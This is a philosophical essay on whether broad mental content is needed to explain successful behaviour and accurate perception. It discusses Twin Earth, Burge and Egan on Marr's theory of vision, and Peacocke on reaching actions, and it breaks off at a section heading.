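# Broad Content and the Explanation of Successful and Reliable Behaviour

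## Two questions about behaviour: why it happened and why it succeeded

The content of a mental state is what the state represents. The belief that it is raining has the content that it is raining, and this content determines when the belief is correct. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued over whether content depends only on what goes on inside a person or is broad, meaning that it also depends on how the person is related to the world. They also disagree about what broad content is needed to explain. Tyler Burge, Christopher Peacocke and the defenders of teleosemantics (theories on which content depends on functions, usually ones that selection or learning produced) hold that psychology needs broad content to explain why behaviour succeeds and why perception is accurate. They can hold this even if events inside the body are enough to explain why the body moved.

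A woman arrives at her office, types 4719 into the keypad by the door and walks in. We can ask why her finger pressed those keys in that order, and why this succeeded in opening the door, as she wanted. A full answer to the first question could run from the light reaching her eyes, through activity in her brain, to signals in the nerves of her hand. That answer isn't enough to explain why she got in, because it would be just as true if the building manager had changed the code overnight without telling her. Her brain would go through the same states and her finger would press the same keys, but the door would stay shut.

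Behaviour succeeds, in this sense, when it meets a standard set by a goal, a function or a task. The woman has a goal she could state. Animals and machines often have no such goal, so the standard has to come from something else. One possible source is what the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that are explained by selection, learning, self-maintenance or design.

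### Content and what carries it

The woman's memory of the code is, physically, some pattern in her brain. Philosophers call a physical state that carries a content the vehicle of that content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the difference between vehicle and content with Moniac, a machine that computes how money flows through the British economy by moving water between tanks. The water levels represent national income, imports, tax and so on, but the water flows as it does because of the physics of water and the layout of the pipes. Shea thinks brains are similar, because the internal transitions and the movements that follow can always be explained causally without mentioning content. In an earlier article, *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) compared such an explanation to a wiring diagram and asked what labelling its nodes with contents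 adds. The diagram stays true wherever the system is, and he answered that the labels help to explain how the system deals with its particular surroundings.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, used a thought experiment to ask whether contents themselves depend on surroundings. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like Earth. The clear liquid in its lakes, which people there call "water", is a compound with a long formula, abbreviated XYZ, and contains no H2O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth may be exact duplicates, down to their interior monologue (the story ignores the water in their bodies). Even so, Oscar1's word "water" applies to H2O and Oscar2's applies to XYZ.

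Putnam drew his conclusion mainly about the meanings of words. Burge extended it to thoughts, and argued that a person's community can matter as much as the local chemistry. In his example, as retold in Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* (1991), a man named Burt believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, since arthritis is a disease of the joints. A duplicate of Burt lives among people who use the word "arthritis" for a disease that also affects the long bones of the leg. When the duplicate says the same words as Burt, he expresses a different belief, which is true.

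A system's internal make-up alone determines its narrow content, so internal duplicates must share it. Broad (or "wide") content depends partly on relations to surroundings, community or history, so internal duplicates can differ in it. Individualism is the view that psychology should classify states only by what is internal to the system.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers in the early twenty-first century denied Burge's thesis that the natures of most representational states depend on matters outside the individual. But someone can accept that thoughts have broad content and still doubt that the breadth explains anything.

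### Why individualists look inside

The main motive for individualism comes from thinking about duplicates. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, imagined an atom-for-atom replica of a person. Given the same stimulation, the two will make the same movements, so any difference between them seems irrelevant to a theory of why people do what they do. Stich's example is a student, Jones, who writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. Jones believes this, and perhaps he also knows it. If the person who told him had only been guessing, Jones would not have known it, but he would have written the same sentence. Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion from the claim that science sorts things by their causal powers. He imagined calling every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain dime of his is heads up and a T-particle while it is tails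 up. Turning the dime over would change the type of every particle without changing how any of them behaves. Sorting the thoughts of duplicates by the liquid in their lakes seemed to him just as pointless.

Burge's reply, which Egan quotes with approval, is that "causation is local" while classification need not be. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by its origin, and this doesn't commit them to action at a distance. Egan adds the example of a company that builds two physically identical answering machines. One goes to a single person and plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other goes to the Isle of View Hotel and plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines make the same sounds but give different messages, so nobody can infer, just from sameness inside, that two systems do the same thing under every description. But the example also supports the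 opposing side, because the different settings account for the different messages, and it would be silly to conclude that the two machines must be in different kinds of internal state.

Stich was right about why Jones wrote the sentence. The belief explains it, and the truth of the belief adds nothing. But an examiner who gives marks for true answers will give Jones a mark only if there really is no greatest prime, and nothing about replicas shows that the truth of the belief is irrelevant to whether Jones gets the mark.

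### The argument for broad content, and its gap

Another of Stich's cases shows this, although he used it for a different purpose. In 1700 a man on Earth hears, from a source he trusts completely, that lizards dissolve in water. He tries to dissolve one and fails, because the story is false. His duplicate on the other planet hears a story that sounds the same but is true there, because some of that planet's lizards dissolve in XYZ. If the duplicate tries it with one of those lizards, he makes the same movements as the man on Earth, but his lizard dissolves.

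Stich concluded that the men's beliefs, since one is true and the other false, must be of different types, and that beliefs typed in this way therefore have no place in a psychology limited to what replicas share. A defender of broad content can start from the same case and argue in the opposite direction:

1. Success is a relation between behaviour and surroundings. The same movement can meet a standard in one place and miss it in another.
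2. Internal duplicates can therefore make the same movements and differ in success.
3. What the duplicates share cannot explain a difference between them, so whatever explains it must lie at least partly outside them.
4. Broad content depends partly on what lies outside, and duplicates can differ in it. So broad content is the outside factor that explains the difference in success.

The first three steps are hard to reject, but the fourth does not follow from them. Even if the explanation lies partly outside the agent, content need not be the outside part that explains the result. In the lizard case, chemistry seems to be enough. The second man's bowl held XYZ, and lizards of that sort dissolve in XYZ. Anyone who knew this, and knew what movements he was going to make, could have predicted the result without considering what he was thinking about. Philosophers use the term "factorised explanation"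 for an explanation that describes the internal state and the surroundings separately and leaves content out.

Egan identified the gap in a related debate about whether duplicates on the two planets count as behaving differently. She wrote that critics of individualism must show both that the behaviours differ and that different mental states explain this better than "aspects of their different environments" do. They had not argued for the second claim. That argument is also missing when the difference to be explained is that one duplicate succeeds and the other fails.

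The example of the woman at the keypad shows that step 4 needs repair anyway. On both the ordinary morning and the morning after the code was secretly changed, she believes of the same door that its code is 4719, and she has the same history with it. The broad content of her belief is the same, so a difference in content cannot explain why she gets in only on the ordinary morning. She gets in then because her belief is true, and fails after the change because it is false. The defender should therefore say that her success is explained by the truth of her belief, and that broad content matters because it determines what has to be the case for the belief to be true. Narrow content could not easily take over that role because, as Stich (2011) describes it in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, it does not determine truth conditions, which typically concern the world beyond the head.

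This claim is better, but it faces the same rival explanation. Her belief was true because the code was 4719, so one can say that the code was 4719 and that she pressed those keys, without mentioning her belief.

Shea argues cautiously for broad content: if the thing to be explained involves the surroundings, then properties that involve the surroundings are "good candidates" to explain it. He accepts that content must still offer a better explanation than the factorised one. He rejects as too strong the demand, which he traces to Daniel Dennett, that content should explain something nothing else could. The weaker standard seems fair, since many good scientific explanations have a more laborious substitute, but it requires a way to tell which explanation is better.

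One obvious measure is generality, which can count against broad content as well as for it. Egan borrows an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, in which a diary written on either Earth or Twin Earth, nobody knows which, contains the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." A reader understands at once why the diarist stayed on shore. Giving one explanation for H2O and another for XYZ would lose a generalisation that covers both. Similarly, if staying on shore kept the diarist safe, it did so because the sea was rough, whatever its chemical formula. A defender of broad content therefore has to find cases in which a description of what the states represent captures something that even a complete list of plain facts about the surroundings would miss. An animal's perception or a language model's answers might provide such a case, but the defender would have to show this separately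 for each.

### One success, a rate of success, and accuracy

A single success can be luck, and an explanation of it need not look beyond that one occasion. For example, a stranger who guesses at a four-digit code will open the door about once in ten thousand tries. When he does, the full explanation is that he pressed 4719 and the code was 4719.

Reliability is success or accuracy across a range of occasions. Suppose the manager changes the code every Monday and emails the new one to the staff, and the woman gets in on fifty Mondays in a row. Fifty explanations of the form "she pressed this and the code was that" would all be true, but they wouldn't explain why the two kept matching. They kept matching because the emails made her memory vary with the code. A relation between her internal states and the lock that held from week to week thus explains her record. Shea has this sort of record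 in mind when he says that a system which works by processing representations achieves a useful match between inputs and outputs "not just by chance".

Content is much more likely to help explain reliable success than a single success. But we could still describe the relation as a correlation between the woman's brain states and the lock's settings, maintained by a weekly email, without saying that those states represent anything. A success rate also has to be stated for a particular range of situations. The woman's memories always get her through her own door, but they would be useless at the building across the street.

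Accuracy is different again, because it belongs to a perception, a belief or an answer, which can be accurate without any action succeeding. Shea distinguishes indicative content, which is correct if the world already matches it, from imperative content, which is satisfied if someone or something changes the world to match it. The woman's memory of the code is correct or incorrect before she touches the keypad. She may remember the code correctly and still fail to get in because the battery in the lock is dead. She may also misremember it as 4791, accidentally swap the last two digits as she types, and get in.

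Content enters earlier when we explain accuracy, because calling a perception accurate already treats it as representing something. Content is therefore part of what needs explaining, whatever the explanation itself contains. Peacocke argues that a theory that mentions only non-semantic states, which it identifies without reference to what they represent, will leave contentful states unexplained. Egan (1999) disagrees, arguing in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* that a question about the surroundings can be answered in terms of states that a theorist classifies narrowly. A device will compute the same mathematical function in any environment, but computing it will enable an organism to see only in some environments. On her view, the theorist still has to interpret the states as representing features of the scene, and so give them broad contents, to show that the computation amounts to seeing.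 She denies only that these contents make the states the computational states they are.

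## The visual system: Burge on explaining accurate perception

Defenders of broad content have looked for a science that already uses it, and their main example has been the science of vision. In *Vision* (1982) the neuroscientist David Marr set out to explain how people work out the shapes and positions of things around them from the light that reaches their eyes. The image on each retina is flat, and infinitely many arrangements of objects could have produced it. For example, a small ball nearby can cast the same image as a bigger ball further away. Yet people usually see correctly which of the two is in front of them.

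Marr thought this was possible because the physical world is regular. Most objects are rigid, most surfaces are smooth, and a point on a surface is in only one place at a time. He called such regularities natural constraints. They make an image much less ambiguous than it would be if the world could be any way at all.

The constraints belong to the computational level, the most abstract of the three levels at which Marr described the visual system. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, explains the levels with Marr's example of a cash register. At the computational level we say what the machine does, which is to add, and why adding is the right thing to do. A customer's bill shouldn't depend on the order in which her goods are rung up, and buying something and then returning it should cost her nothing. At the algorithmic level we describe the numerals and the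 procedure, such as carrying when a column comes to more than nine. At the lowest level we describe the hardware. Similarly, a computational account of vision has to explain what the visual system works out from the image and why the result is normally true. Marr used natural constraints to explain why it is normally true.

### Matching two images

Marr's favorite example was seeing depth with two eyes. The eyes look from slightly different positions, so an object's images fall in slightly different places on the two retinas. This difference is called disparity, and the visual system can use it to work out the object's distance. But first it has to match each feature in the left image with the feature in the right image that came from the same object.

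Suppose someone looks at a card with a row of four identical, evenly spaced dots. Each eye's image contains four dots, and any dot in the left image could match any dot in the right, making sixteen possible pairs. In *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, Morton describes the two rules Marr proposed for choosing among these pairs, and the fact about the world that each rule is based on.

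1. Uniqueness: each item in one image may match at most one item in the other. This rule is safe because a point on a surface can occupy only one position at a time. If every dot has a partner, twenty-four ways of pairing them remain.
2. Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. This rule is safe because matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are generally smooth. Most of the twenty-four pairings would put neighbouring dots at very different distances. Only one of them gives all four dots the same disparity, and it pairs the first with the first, the second with the second and so on.

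The visual system then uses geometry to compute distances from the disparities, and the person sees four dots on a flat card. Morton describes Marr's account as essentially a proof that any pairing obeying both rules is correct, provided that the images contain enough detail. Detail matters because, on a long strip of dotted wallpaper, pairing every dot with its neighbour's image would be just as smooth but would give the wrong distance.

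The proof also depends on what the person is looking at. In a snowstorm, neighbouring flakes lie at unrelated distances, so a process that favoured smooth pairings would tend to pair the flakes wrongly, even though it would run exactly as it does when the person looks at the card. Psychologists often say that the visual system "assumes" that surfaces are smooth, but they don't have to suppose that the brain contains a statement about surfaces. According to Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, such an assumption is built into the mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism will succeed if the assumption is true.

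Marr's explanation of why people see depth accurately thus looks factorised, with one part giving the rules and the other giving the facts about surfaces that make the rules reliable. But Marr wanted to explain accuracy, which already involves content, so both sides of the dispute about him can agree that content plays some role. They disagree about whether it is broad and whether it belongs to the theory itself.

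### Burge's argument and the man who sees shadows

Burge argued in "Individualism and Psychology" (1986) that Marr's theory classifies visual states by their broad contents. Egan sets out his argument in seven steps, which in plainer words are these:

1. Marr's theory is intentional, meaning that it describes visual states by what they represent.
2. What the theory's basic states represent depends on the physical things that normally cause them and to which they normally apply.
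3. So if other things had regularly caused those states, the states would have represented something else.
4. The surroundings, and perhaps the laws of optics, could have differed in this way while everything in the subject's eyes and nervous system stayed the same.
5. In that case the subject's visual states would have had different contents, in spite of his identical physical history.
6. The theory classifies some perceptual states by their contents.
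7. So individualism is false of the theory of vision.

Burge illustrated step 4 with a man who often sees small shadows on a surface. These shadows normally put his visual system into a certain state. Occasionally a crack of about the same size puts it into that state too, and he sees the crack as a shadow. Burge then imagined different optical conditions, in which the man's body has the same physical history but cracks normally cause the state and shadows of that kind play no part. In this second situation, Burge argued, the man sees cracks as cracks, so the state that was mistaken about a crack in the first situation is now correct.

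The argument depends mainly on step 2. Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, traces this step to two claims about Marr's work. One is that the visual system evolved to exploit regularities in its normal surroundings. The other is that Marr wanted to explain success at seeing, and therefore assigned contents that are true in the normal case. If we took the second man's states to represent shadows, he would be wrong almost every time, and there would be no success to explain. Burge saw some truth in the slogan that "mistakes presuppose a background of veridicality".

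The argument therefore gives us no reason to distinguish the two situations if we only ask why the man's eyes moved as they did.

### Shadows, cracks, or either

In "Seeing What is Not There" (1989), Gabriel Segal rejected step 2. He accepted that Marr's theory is about states with content, but held that the content is narrow and so is the same in both of Burge's situations. On this reading, the man's state represents something that could equally be a small shadow or a crack, not specifically a shadow. His vision is therefore accurate when a crack causes the state in the first situation, and he is mistaken only if he then judges that the mark is a shadow.

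Segal reasoned, according to Egan, that what a stage of visual processing represents is tightly constrained by what the next stage uses. The two men's later processing is exactly the same, so it is hard to see how it could use the difference between shadows and cracks.

Marr's account of how the visual system finds edges gives Segal some support. In Francescotti's description, filters of several sizes respond to light in the image, each sensitive to its own range of fine or coarse detail. Each filter picks out the places where the intensity changes suddenly. If several filters pick out the same place, the visual system treats this as evidence of a single physical thing there, such as an edge, a contour or a shadow. This inference is good only because of another natural constraint, which Marr called spatial localisation: each thing that causes a sudden change of intensity is in one place,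 not scattered about or made up of waves. But cracks are as localised as shadows, so the constraint explains why the edge detector gets things right without favouring either of them. A content that covers both would be enough at this stage.

Segal's reasoning would apply equally to a third possible cause and a fourth, and it is hard to see where he should stop. Egan objects that his contents would have to be "wildly disjunctive", with a separate clause for every possible normal cause of a state. She also doubts that such a content could explain anything that an uninterpreted feature of the image could not. Such contents raise a further problem if we are trying to explain accuracy. A state that represents "whatever could have caused this" can hardly be wrong, so we don't need a theory to explain why it is usually right.

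Altschul (2015) defends Burge against a related worry about disjunctive contents. He argues that if Burge's general view of perception is true, a perceptual state cannot represent a disjunctive property that rules out error. That may reassure people who already agree with Burge, but Segal denied the view Altschul starts from.

In any case, Segal's reply changes little in Marr's explanation of accuracy. Segal would still have to mention spatial localisation to explain why the edge detector is reliable, and smooth surfaces to explain why people see depth correctly. He changes only what the visual states have to match to be accurate.

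Francescotti also keeps the constraints. He agrees that Marr refers to the surroundings to say which features people detect, to explain why they detect them reliably, and to decide which contents to assign, but he denies that this makes the contents broad. He imagines psychologists who study an unfamiliar animal and are convinced that its brain alone fixes what its visual states represent. They would still have to find out whether the animal can tell an edge from a shadow, and in what conditions. If it turned out to be very bad at detecting three-dimensional shape, they would probably not credit it with the representations of solid shapes that Marr credited to humans. They would be using facts about the surroundings as evidence of what the states represent, but it would not follow that those facts are part of what gives the states their content.

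Francescotti considers the reply that a visual system only counts as processing information about something if it usually gets that thing right. He answers that Marr's method requires accuracy only of the typical human, so a particular person in unsuitable surroundings might see most things wrongly. This is convincing for someone who has just arrived in a strange place, but Burge also had in mind a species that interacts "reliably and successfully" with different properties. If the man's ancestors had always lived among cracks and had done well by responding to them, Francescotti's view would imply that the typical member of the species was wrong about cracks. It would be very odd to explain the success of their vision by saying that it gave them information about shadows.

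### Egan on the computation and its interpretation

Egan disputes step 1. Marr describes the visual system in terms of edges and surfaces, but she argues that these descriptions only help readers understand the theory and are not part of it. In the later article, Egan supports this by distinguishing two mappings. The first maps physical states of the brain to symbols, and it alone determines which computation the brain is performing. The second gives the symbols contents by mapping them to things in the world, such as distances. Physical duplicates must have the same symbols, because any reason for finding a symbol in one would be a reason for finding it in the other, but the second mapping can give those symbols different contents in each duplicate.

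Her best evidence is a formula that Marr gave for the first filtering of the image:

∇²G ∗ I(x, y)

I(x, y) is the intensity of light at each point in the image. G is a bell-shaped function that blurs the image slightly, and ∗ means that the filter is applied across the whole image. The operator ∇² adds up how fast the slope of the intensity is changing in the x and y directions. The intensity changes sharply where the result passes through zero, and the edge detector uses these places. Marr called the formula a precise specification, from a computational point of view, of what the retina does. It has no terms for shadows, cracks or anything else outside the eye.

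Egan borrows another example from the philosopher Martin Davies. Part of a visual system, the "visex", works out features of an object's surface from the disparity between the two eyes' images. Another creature's auditory system contains a physically identical part, the "audex", which works out properties of sounds. If we swapped the two parts, neither creature would behave any differently. Egan concludes that the parts perform the same computation, although one provides information about surfaces and the other about sounds.

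Because the second mapping can differ between duplicates, Egan, unlike Segal, can treat the contents theorists assign as broad and still call Marr's theory individualistic. She also thinks that keeping the two mappings apart allows us to understand failure. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four non-coplanar points are enough to fix their arrangement in space, provided that they belong to a rigid body. A mechanism that relies on rigidity will usually be right about shape in our world. In a world of things that constantly stretched and wobbled, the same mechanism would work the same way but would often be wrong. We can say this because we have described the mechanism independently of its environment. To explain why it succeeds here, we have to add that most things here are rigid.

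Morton agrees about failure but thinks the theory should include the contents. At its computational level, he says, the theory has to describe the function that the visual system computes, state the conditions in which this function gives a true representation of some feature of the scene, and identify the physical facts that make those conditions likely. Stating the conditions for a true representation requires saying what is represented. Ullman's theorem, for example, is about the arrangement of points in space and would be useless to Marr if it were only about numbers.

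Egan and Morton may disagree about little more than what the word "theory" covers. Egan herself thinks that a satisfactory theory of vision should help us understand how vision contributes to success or failure. She puts the contents and the facts about the surroundings in a wider explanation that includes the computational theory, while Morton puts them in the theory itself. Either way, they are part of the explanation of why people see accurately. If Egan is right, step 1 of Burge's argument is false and his conclusion about how the theory classifies states doesn't follow, but the explanation of accuracy still holds and still uses broad contents.

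### How far can a theorist reassign contents?

Burge's argument lets a theorist give physically identical states different contents in different surroundings so that they are mostly true. A theorist could easily abuse this freedom and make any visual system look accurate by deciding that its states represent whatever is in front of it.

Morton shows how easy this would be with the standard definition of computing a function. Let P be the physical process that takes a state c of the mechanism to its next state, and let I be the interpretation that assigns contents to states. The mechanism computes the function F if

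I(P(c)) = F(I(c)).

In words, we get the same answer whether we let the mechanism run and then interpret the result, or interpret its starting state and then apply the function. If we can choose any interpretation I, every physical system computes every function, so even a rock would count as computing distances.

His remedy is to require that, within one theory, the same physical state always gets the same content. When the man in Burge's first situation looks at a crack, his state must still represent a shadow, because it represents shadows the rest of the time. Otherwise we couldn't say that he made a mistake. As Morton argued earlier, a theory of perception cannot explain misperception unless contents stay fixed when their normal cause is missing.

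A second theory with different contents can still be right for a physically identical system elsewhere, but only if some other feature of the scene depends on the visual input in a suitable way and the system's processing amounts to computing that dependence. Later stages of processing, which use the outputs, must also make sense under the new interpretation. Morton thinks that such situations are possible but hard to imagine in detail, and he doesn't find Burge's examples convincing. Moving someone to a world of wobbling objects would normally just make her vision inaccurate. Burge's conclusion holds only for surroundings in which the same processing would be accurate about something else, a much narrower class than his examples suggest.

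### Accuracy in Burge's later work

Burge returned to the subject in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), drawing on perceptual psychology as a whole. According to the summary in *Reflecting Nature*, he argued that the science presupposes that perceptual states can be accurate about physical things, and that its success suggests that such states are real. He sees himself as spelling out a framework that psychologists had been using implicitly.

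Burge also tried to say where this framework stops applying. Many states register information about the surroundings without being perceptions. The strip in a thermostat, for example, bends as the air warms, and its function is to do so. Saying that the bend "represents" the temperature adds nothing to an account of how the thermostat works. Burge says the same of the human sense of smell. In his view, perception begins with the constancies, which are capacities to keep seeing a feature of a thing as the same while the stimulation changes. When a friend walks away from you, her image on your retina gets smaller, but she doesn't look as if she is shrinking.

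The perception of shades of grey shows what accuracy adds here. The amount of light that a surface sends to the eye depends on both its shade and how strongly it is lit, so a dark surface in sunlight can match a pale one in the shade. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr describe a theory by the psychologist Alan Gilchrist and his colleagues on which the visual system treats the surface that sends the most light as white. This rule works well enough in most scenes, but it would make a grey surface look white in a scene that contains nothing paler. The theory explains both correct perceptions and errors, and we need to know what shade a surface looks to a person to tell which has occurred.

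Ganson and colleagues agree with Burge that philosophers should look at successful explanations in psychology, but they argue that he gets the psychology wrong, beginning with his link between perception and the constancies. When you look at something close, your eyes turn inwards, and the angles at which they point are enough to fix the distance to the spot you are looking at. Burge treats this as a clear case of perception and as an example of "distance constancy". Ganson and colleagues reply that distance constancy plays no part in psychologists' explanations, and that the visual system needs no assumption about the world here because it can get the distance from the angles and some geometry. Burge says that the angles don't settle whether there is an object at that spot, but Ganson and colleagues answer that the visual system didn't have to work that out.

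Their other example is the fruit fly, which turns to follow movement in its surroundings. When it turns left, the scene sweeps to the right across its eyes, and if it followed that movement too, it would turn back and be stuck. It has to distinguish its own movement from the world's, and it can plausibly do this with signals from its motor system, again without any assumption about the surroundings. So a capacity that looks like a constancy can exist without a natural constraint.

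Both examples count against Burge's claim that the constancies are the mark of perception. One could give up that claim without changing Marr's explanation of how people match two images or Gilchrist's explanation of how they see shades of grey, since both clearly rely on assumptions about the world.

Ganson and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, they compare a rat that has learned to look for food near white walls with a bacterium that swims towards a suitable temperature. If food were no longer found near white walls, the rat would stop visiting them. The bacterium would go on responding in the same way even if its receptor states no longer indicated what they used to. So what the states indicate makes a difference to the rat's behaviour but not to the bacterium's. An animal with an inborn, inflexible reaction to something it sees is like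 the bacterium. Its visual system may use constancies and natural constraints, but the content of the visual state makes no difference to its behaviour.

This is a good reason to doubt that content explains why the animal moves. But Burge's claim was about why its perception is accurate, and content may be needed to explain that even if it isn't needed to explain the movement. The objection threatens his claim only when combined with Ganson and colleagues' view that most psychologists use "representation" in a thin sense that would apply to a thermostat. If they are right, psychologists are really explaining how animals reliably discriminate one distance or shade from another, and a factorised explanation could be enough for that.

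A defender of Burge might point to illusions, because a theory like Gilchrist's predicts what shade a grey surface will wrongly appear to be, not just that the visual system will fail to discriminate it. But a thermostat that reads two degrees too high is also wrong by a definite amount, and no one thinks it perceives the temperature. Burge relied on the constancies to distinguish perception from cases like the thermostat, so he can't dismiss the objections about distance and direction, even though they don't affect Marr's explanation of depth.

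## A reach for a cup: Peacocke on explaining where a movement ends up

Christopher Peacocke made a claim about action similar to the one Burge made about seeing. The individualist's case looks strongest for action, because events in the brain and nerves seem to explain a movement completely.

A thirsty woman sees a cup of water on the table, reaches out and takes hold of it. We would normally say she did this because she wanted a drink and saw one in front of her, which is how Brewer explains a similar case in *Levels of Explanation and the Individuation of Events*. An individualist will say that the state of her brain moved her arm. The same state would have moved it in the same way if someone had taken the cup away an instant earlier, too late for her to notice.

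Peacocke's answer, in "Externalist Explanation" (1993), depends on what we are trying to explain. The woman's elbow straightened by sixty degrees, which it could have done in an empty room. But her hand also moved towards the cup, and this property of her movement is relational, since it depends on where the cup was. Peacocke held that mental states whose nature depends on relations to the surroundings explain relational properties of actions, such as this one. He is asking why her hand ended up at the cup, and can therefore let the individualist explain why her elbow straightened.

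The argument relies on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. If the woman's hand went to the cup because she saw where it was, we can expect both of these to be true:

- If the cup had been further to her left, her hand would have gone further to the left.
- If the cup had been in the same place but she had been sitting across the table, different muscles would have contracted and her hand would still have gone to the cup.

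Her elbow bends differently in each of these situations, and the only thing that stays the same is that her hand goes to the cup. A description of her actual brain state supports neither claim, because it tells us only what her arm will do when she is in that state. To know what she would have done if the cup had been further left, we also need to know what state she would have been in then, which depends on how her states are related to the cup.

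Peacocke had already written about actions directed at particular things in "Demonstrative Thought and Psychological Explanation" (1981). There he defended what he called the Indispensability Thesis, on which a person's attitudes explain her acting on a particular object only if they include a demonstrative thought about it, such as "that cup". Suppose the woman believes that the cup her grandmother gave her is somewhere on a crowded table. That belief won't lead her to reach for the right cup until she can also think "it's that one".

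Peacocke can hold that a relation explains where a movement ends up without denying Jackson's (1995) view, in *Why mental explanations are physical explanations*, that causes in general work through intrinsic properties. Jackson's example is a golf ball that flies off a balcony and breaks a judge's window. The ball's weight, shape and speed explain why the glass broke, and it makes no difference who manufactured the ball or who hit it. But to explain why the ball broke the judge's window and not the neighbour's, we also need to know which way it was flying in relation to the two houses.

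### States below the level of the person

Psychologists also explain behaviour by states the person knows nothing about, such as a stage of visual processing that computes the distance to the cup. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Peacocke (1994) extended his claim to these states. He was arguing against the view, familiar from Egan's reading of Marr, that the computation a system performs doesn't depend on what its states represent.

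Suppose that the woman sees that the cup is forty centimetres away. Peacocke argued that a theory that leaves content out can explain how she comes to be in the underlying brain state, but not why she sees the cup at that distance. Since psychologists want to explain the seeing, he called the result a "massive mismatch between means and ends". He proposed instead that the computation itself operates on contents, deriving the content of a later state from the contents of earlier ones.

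Egan complained that Peacocke had not said clearly what such a computation would be. She also denied that there was any mismatch to repair, because a theorist can add facts about the normal environment to the computational description. She considered a place where light travels along bent paths. The mechanism that gets depth from the two eyes' images would do the same calculation there and produce the same numbers, but the numbers would no longer correspond to distances. If the woman reached for a cup there, she might miss it.

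Peacocke considered a reply of this kind. He allowed that adding assumptions about the normal environment might help to explain how an organism interacts with its surroundings, but he wanted to know why the organism is in states that are partly defined by relations to the environment. Egan answered that a fact of this sort doesn't need an explanation of the same sort, any more than chemistry has to keep the categories of folk science. She also found it odd to demand that states with content be explained by other states with content, since a naturalist hopes to explain content eventually by something more basic.

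She seems right about that. We can explain how a woman became an aunt by describing a birth in another city, without mentioning any earlier aunts, but we have to mention that the mother was her sister. Similarly, an explanation of why someone is in a state with broad content may have to include some relation to their surroundings, though that relation needn't be representational.

Peacocke's concession matters more than his denial when the question is about success. A hand's arrival at a cup is an interaction between an organism and its surroundings, and he had admitted that an internal state and some facts about the environment might explain that.

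### The rival: this state, with the cup there

Peacocke's opponents can also use the golf ball example. The ball was flying in a certain direction and the judge's window was in its way. Together these facts explain why the window broke, and nobody would say that the ball represented the window. Similarly, the woman was in an internal state that would send her hand to a certain spot, and the cup was at that spot. If nothing got in the way, her hand was bound to reach the cup.

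This is the factorised explanation of her success, and it is strong. It includes the cup, so Peacocke can't object that it explains a relational fact by internal facts alone. It also explains why she would have failed if someone had taken the cup away. But it does not refer to what she saw or thought.

Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, describes another way to split an explanation into parts. Boris returned a jacket because he could not afford it. Many philosophers would split this explanation into two stages, in which his finances explain why he believed he couldn't afford the jacket, and the belief explains why he returned it. Stout rejects this order and thinks that explanation by outside facts is more basic, and that we can attribute beliefs and intentions to people only because we can already explain their actions that way.

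Whether or not Stout is right about which comes first, the two-stage explanation includes a connection between belief and fact, since Boris had the belief because of the fact. The factorised explanation of the reach consists only of the woman's state and the cup's location, and both descriptions would be just as true if the two had nothing to do with each other.

### What the conjunction leaves out

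Suppose the woman reaches for the cup many times. Before each reach, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to put the cup on her left or her right, and she succeeds if her hand goes to the side where the cup is.

First suppose that she is blindfolded, so that the direction of her reach is independent of the cup's position. If p is the probability that she reaches left, her probability of success is

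½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

She will succeed half the time whatever her habits are, whether she always reaches left or tosses a coin of her own.

Now take off the blindfold, but suppose that the lights fail on one reach in ten. When she can see the cup she always reaches to the correct side, and in the dark she guesses. Her probability of success is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95.

If she reaches left as often as right in both set-ups, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

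| | Hand left, cup left | Hand right, cup right | Hand and cup on different sides | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Sighted, lights fail one time in ten | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 95% |

In both rows her hand goes left on half the reaches, and the cup is on the left on half the reaches. Separate records of how often each internal state occurred and how often the cup was in each position would therefore be the same for both set-ups. You couldn't tell from them whether she succeeded 50% or 95% of the time. For that, you would need to know how often each state occurred together with each cup position.

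On a single reach, the two set-ups can look the same. Suppose the hand and the cup are both on the left. "She was in the state that sends her hand left, and the cup was on the left" explains why she got the cup, whether or not she was blindfolded. But if she wasn't blindfolded, it omits why she could expect to do as well next time.

In *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, Drayson gives a useful way to measure what is missing. She calls an explanation accurate if what it explains is likely when the explanation holds, and general if what it explains is unlikely when the explanation does not hold. In her example, a man has food poisoning. "It was something he ate" is less accurate than "his chicken was undercooked", because most of what people eat does them no harm. Adding the dish's other ingredients makes the explanation less general, because undercooked chicken would have made him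 ill in any other dish. Drayson says that, other things being equal, we should prefer the more general of two equally accurate explanations.

For the sighted woman, "Her hand went left and the cup was on the left" is perfectly accurate, since success is then certain. But this condition doesn't hold on 52.5% of her reaches, and most of those succeed anyway because her hand and the cup are both on the right. Her success rate on those reaches is 0.475 ÷ 0.525, or about 90%. "She saw where the cup was" is just as accurate, but when she doesn't see where the cup is, her success rate falls to 50%. So the explanation that mentions seeing is much more general.

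The measure can't be the only test of a good explanation. "Her hand and the cup were on the same side" scores perfectly on both counts, but it only restates that she succeeded. Still, the measure does show that the factorised explanation of one reach is a poor explanation of her record, even though nothing in it is false.

### Williamson's burglar

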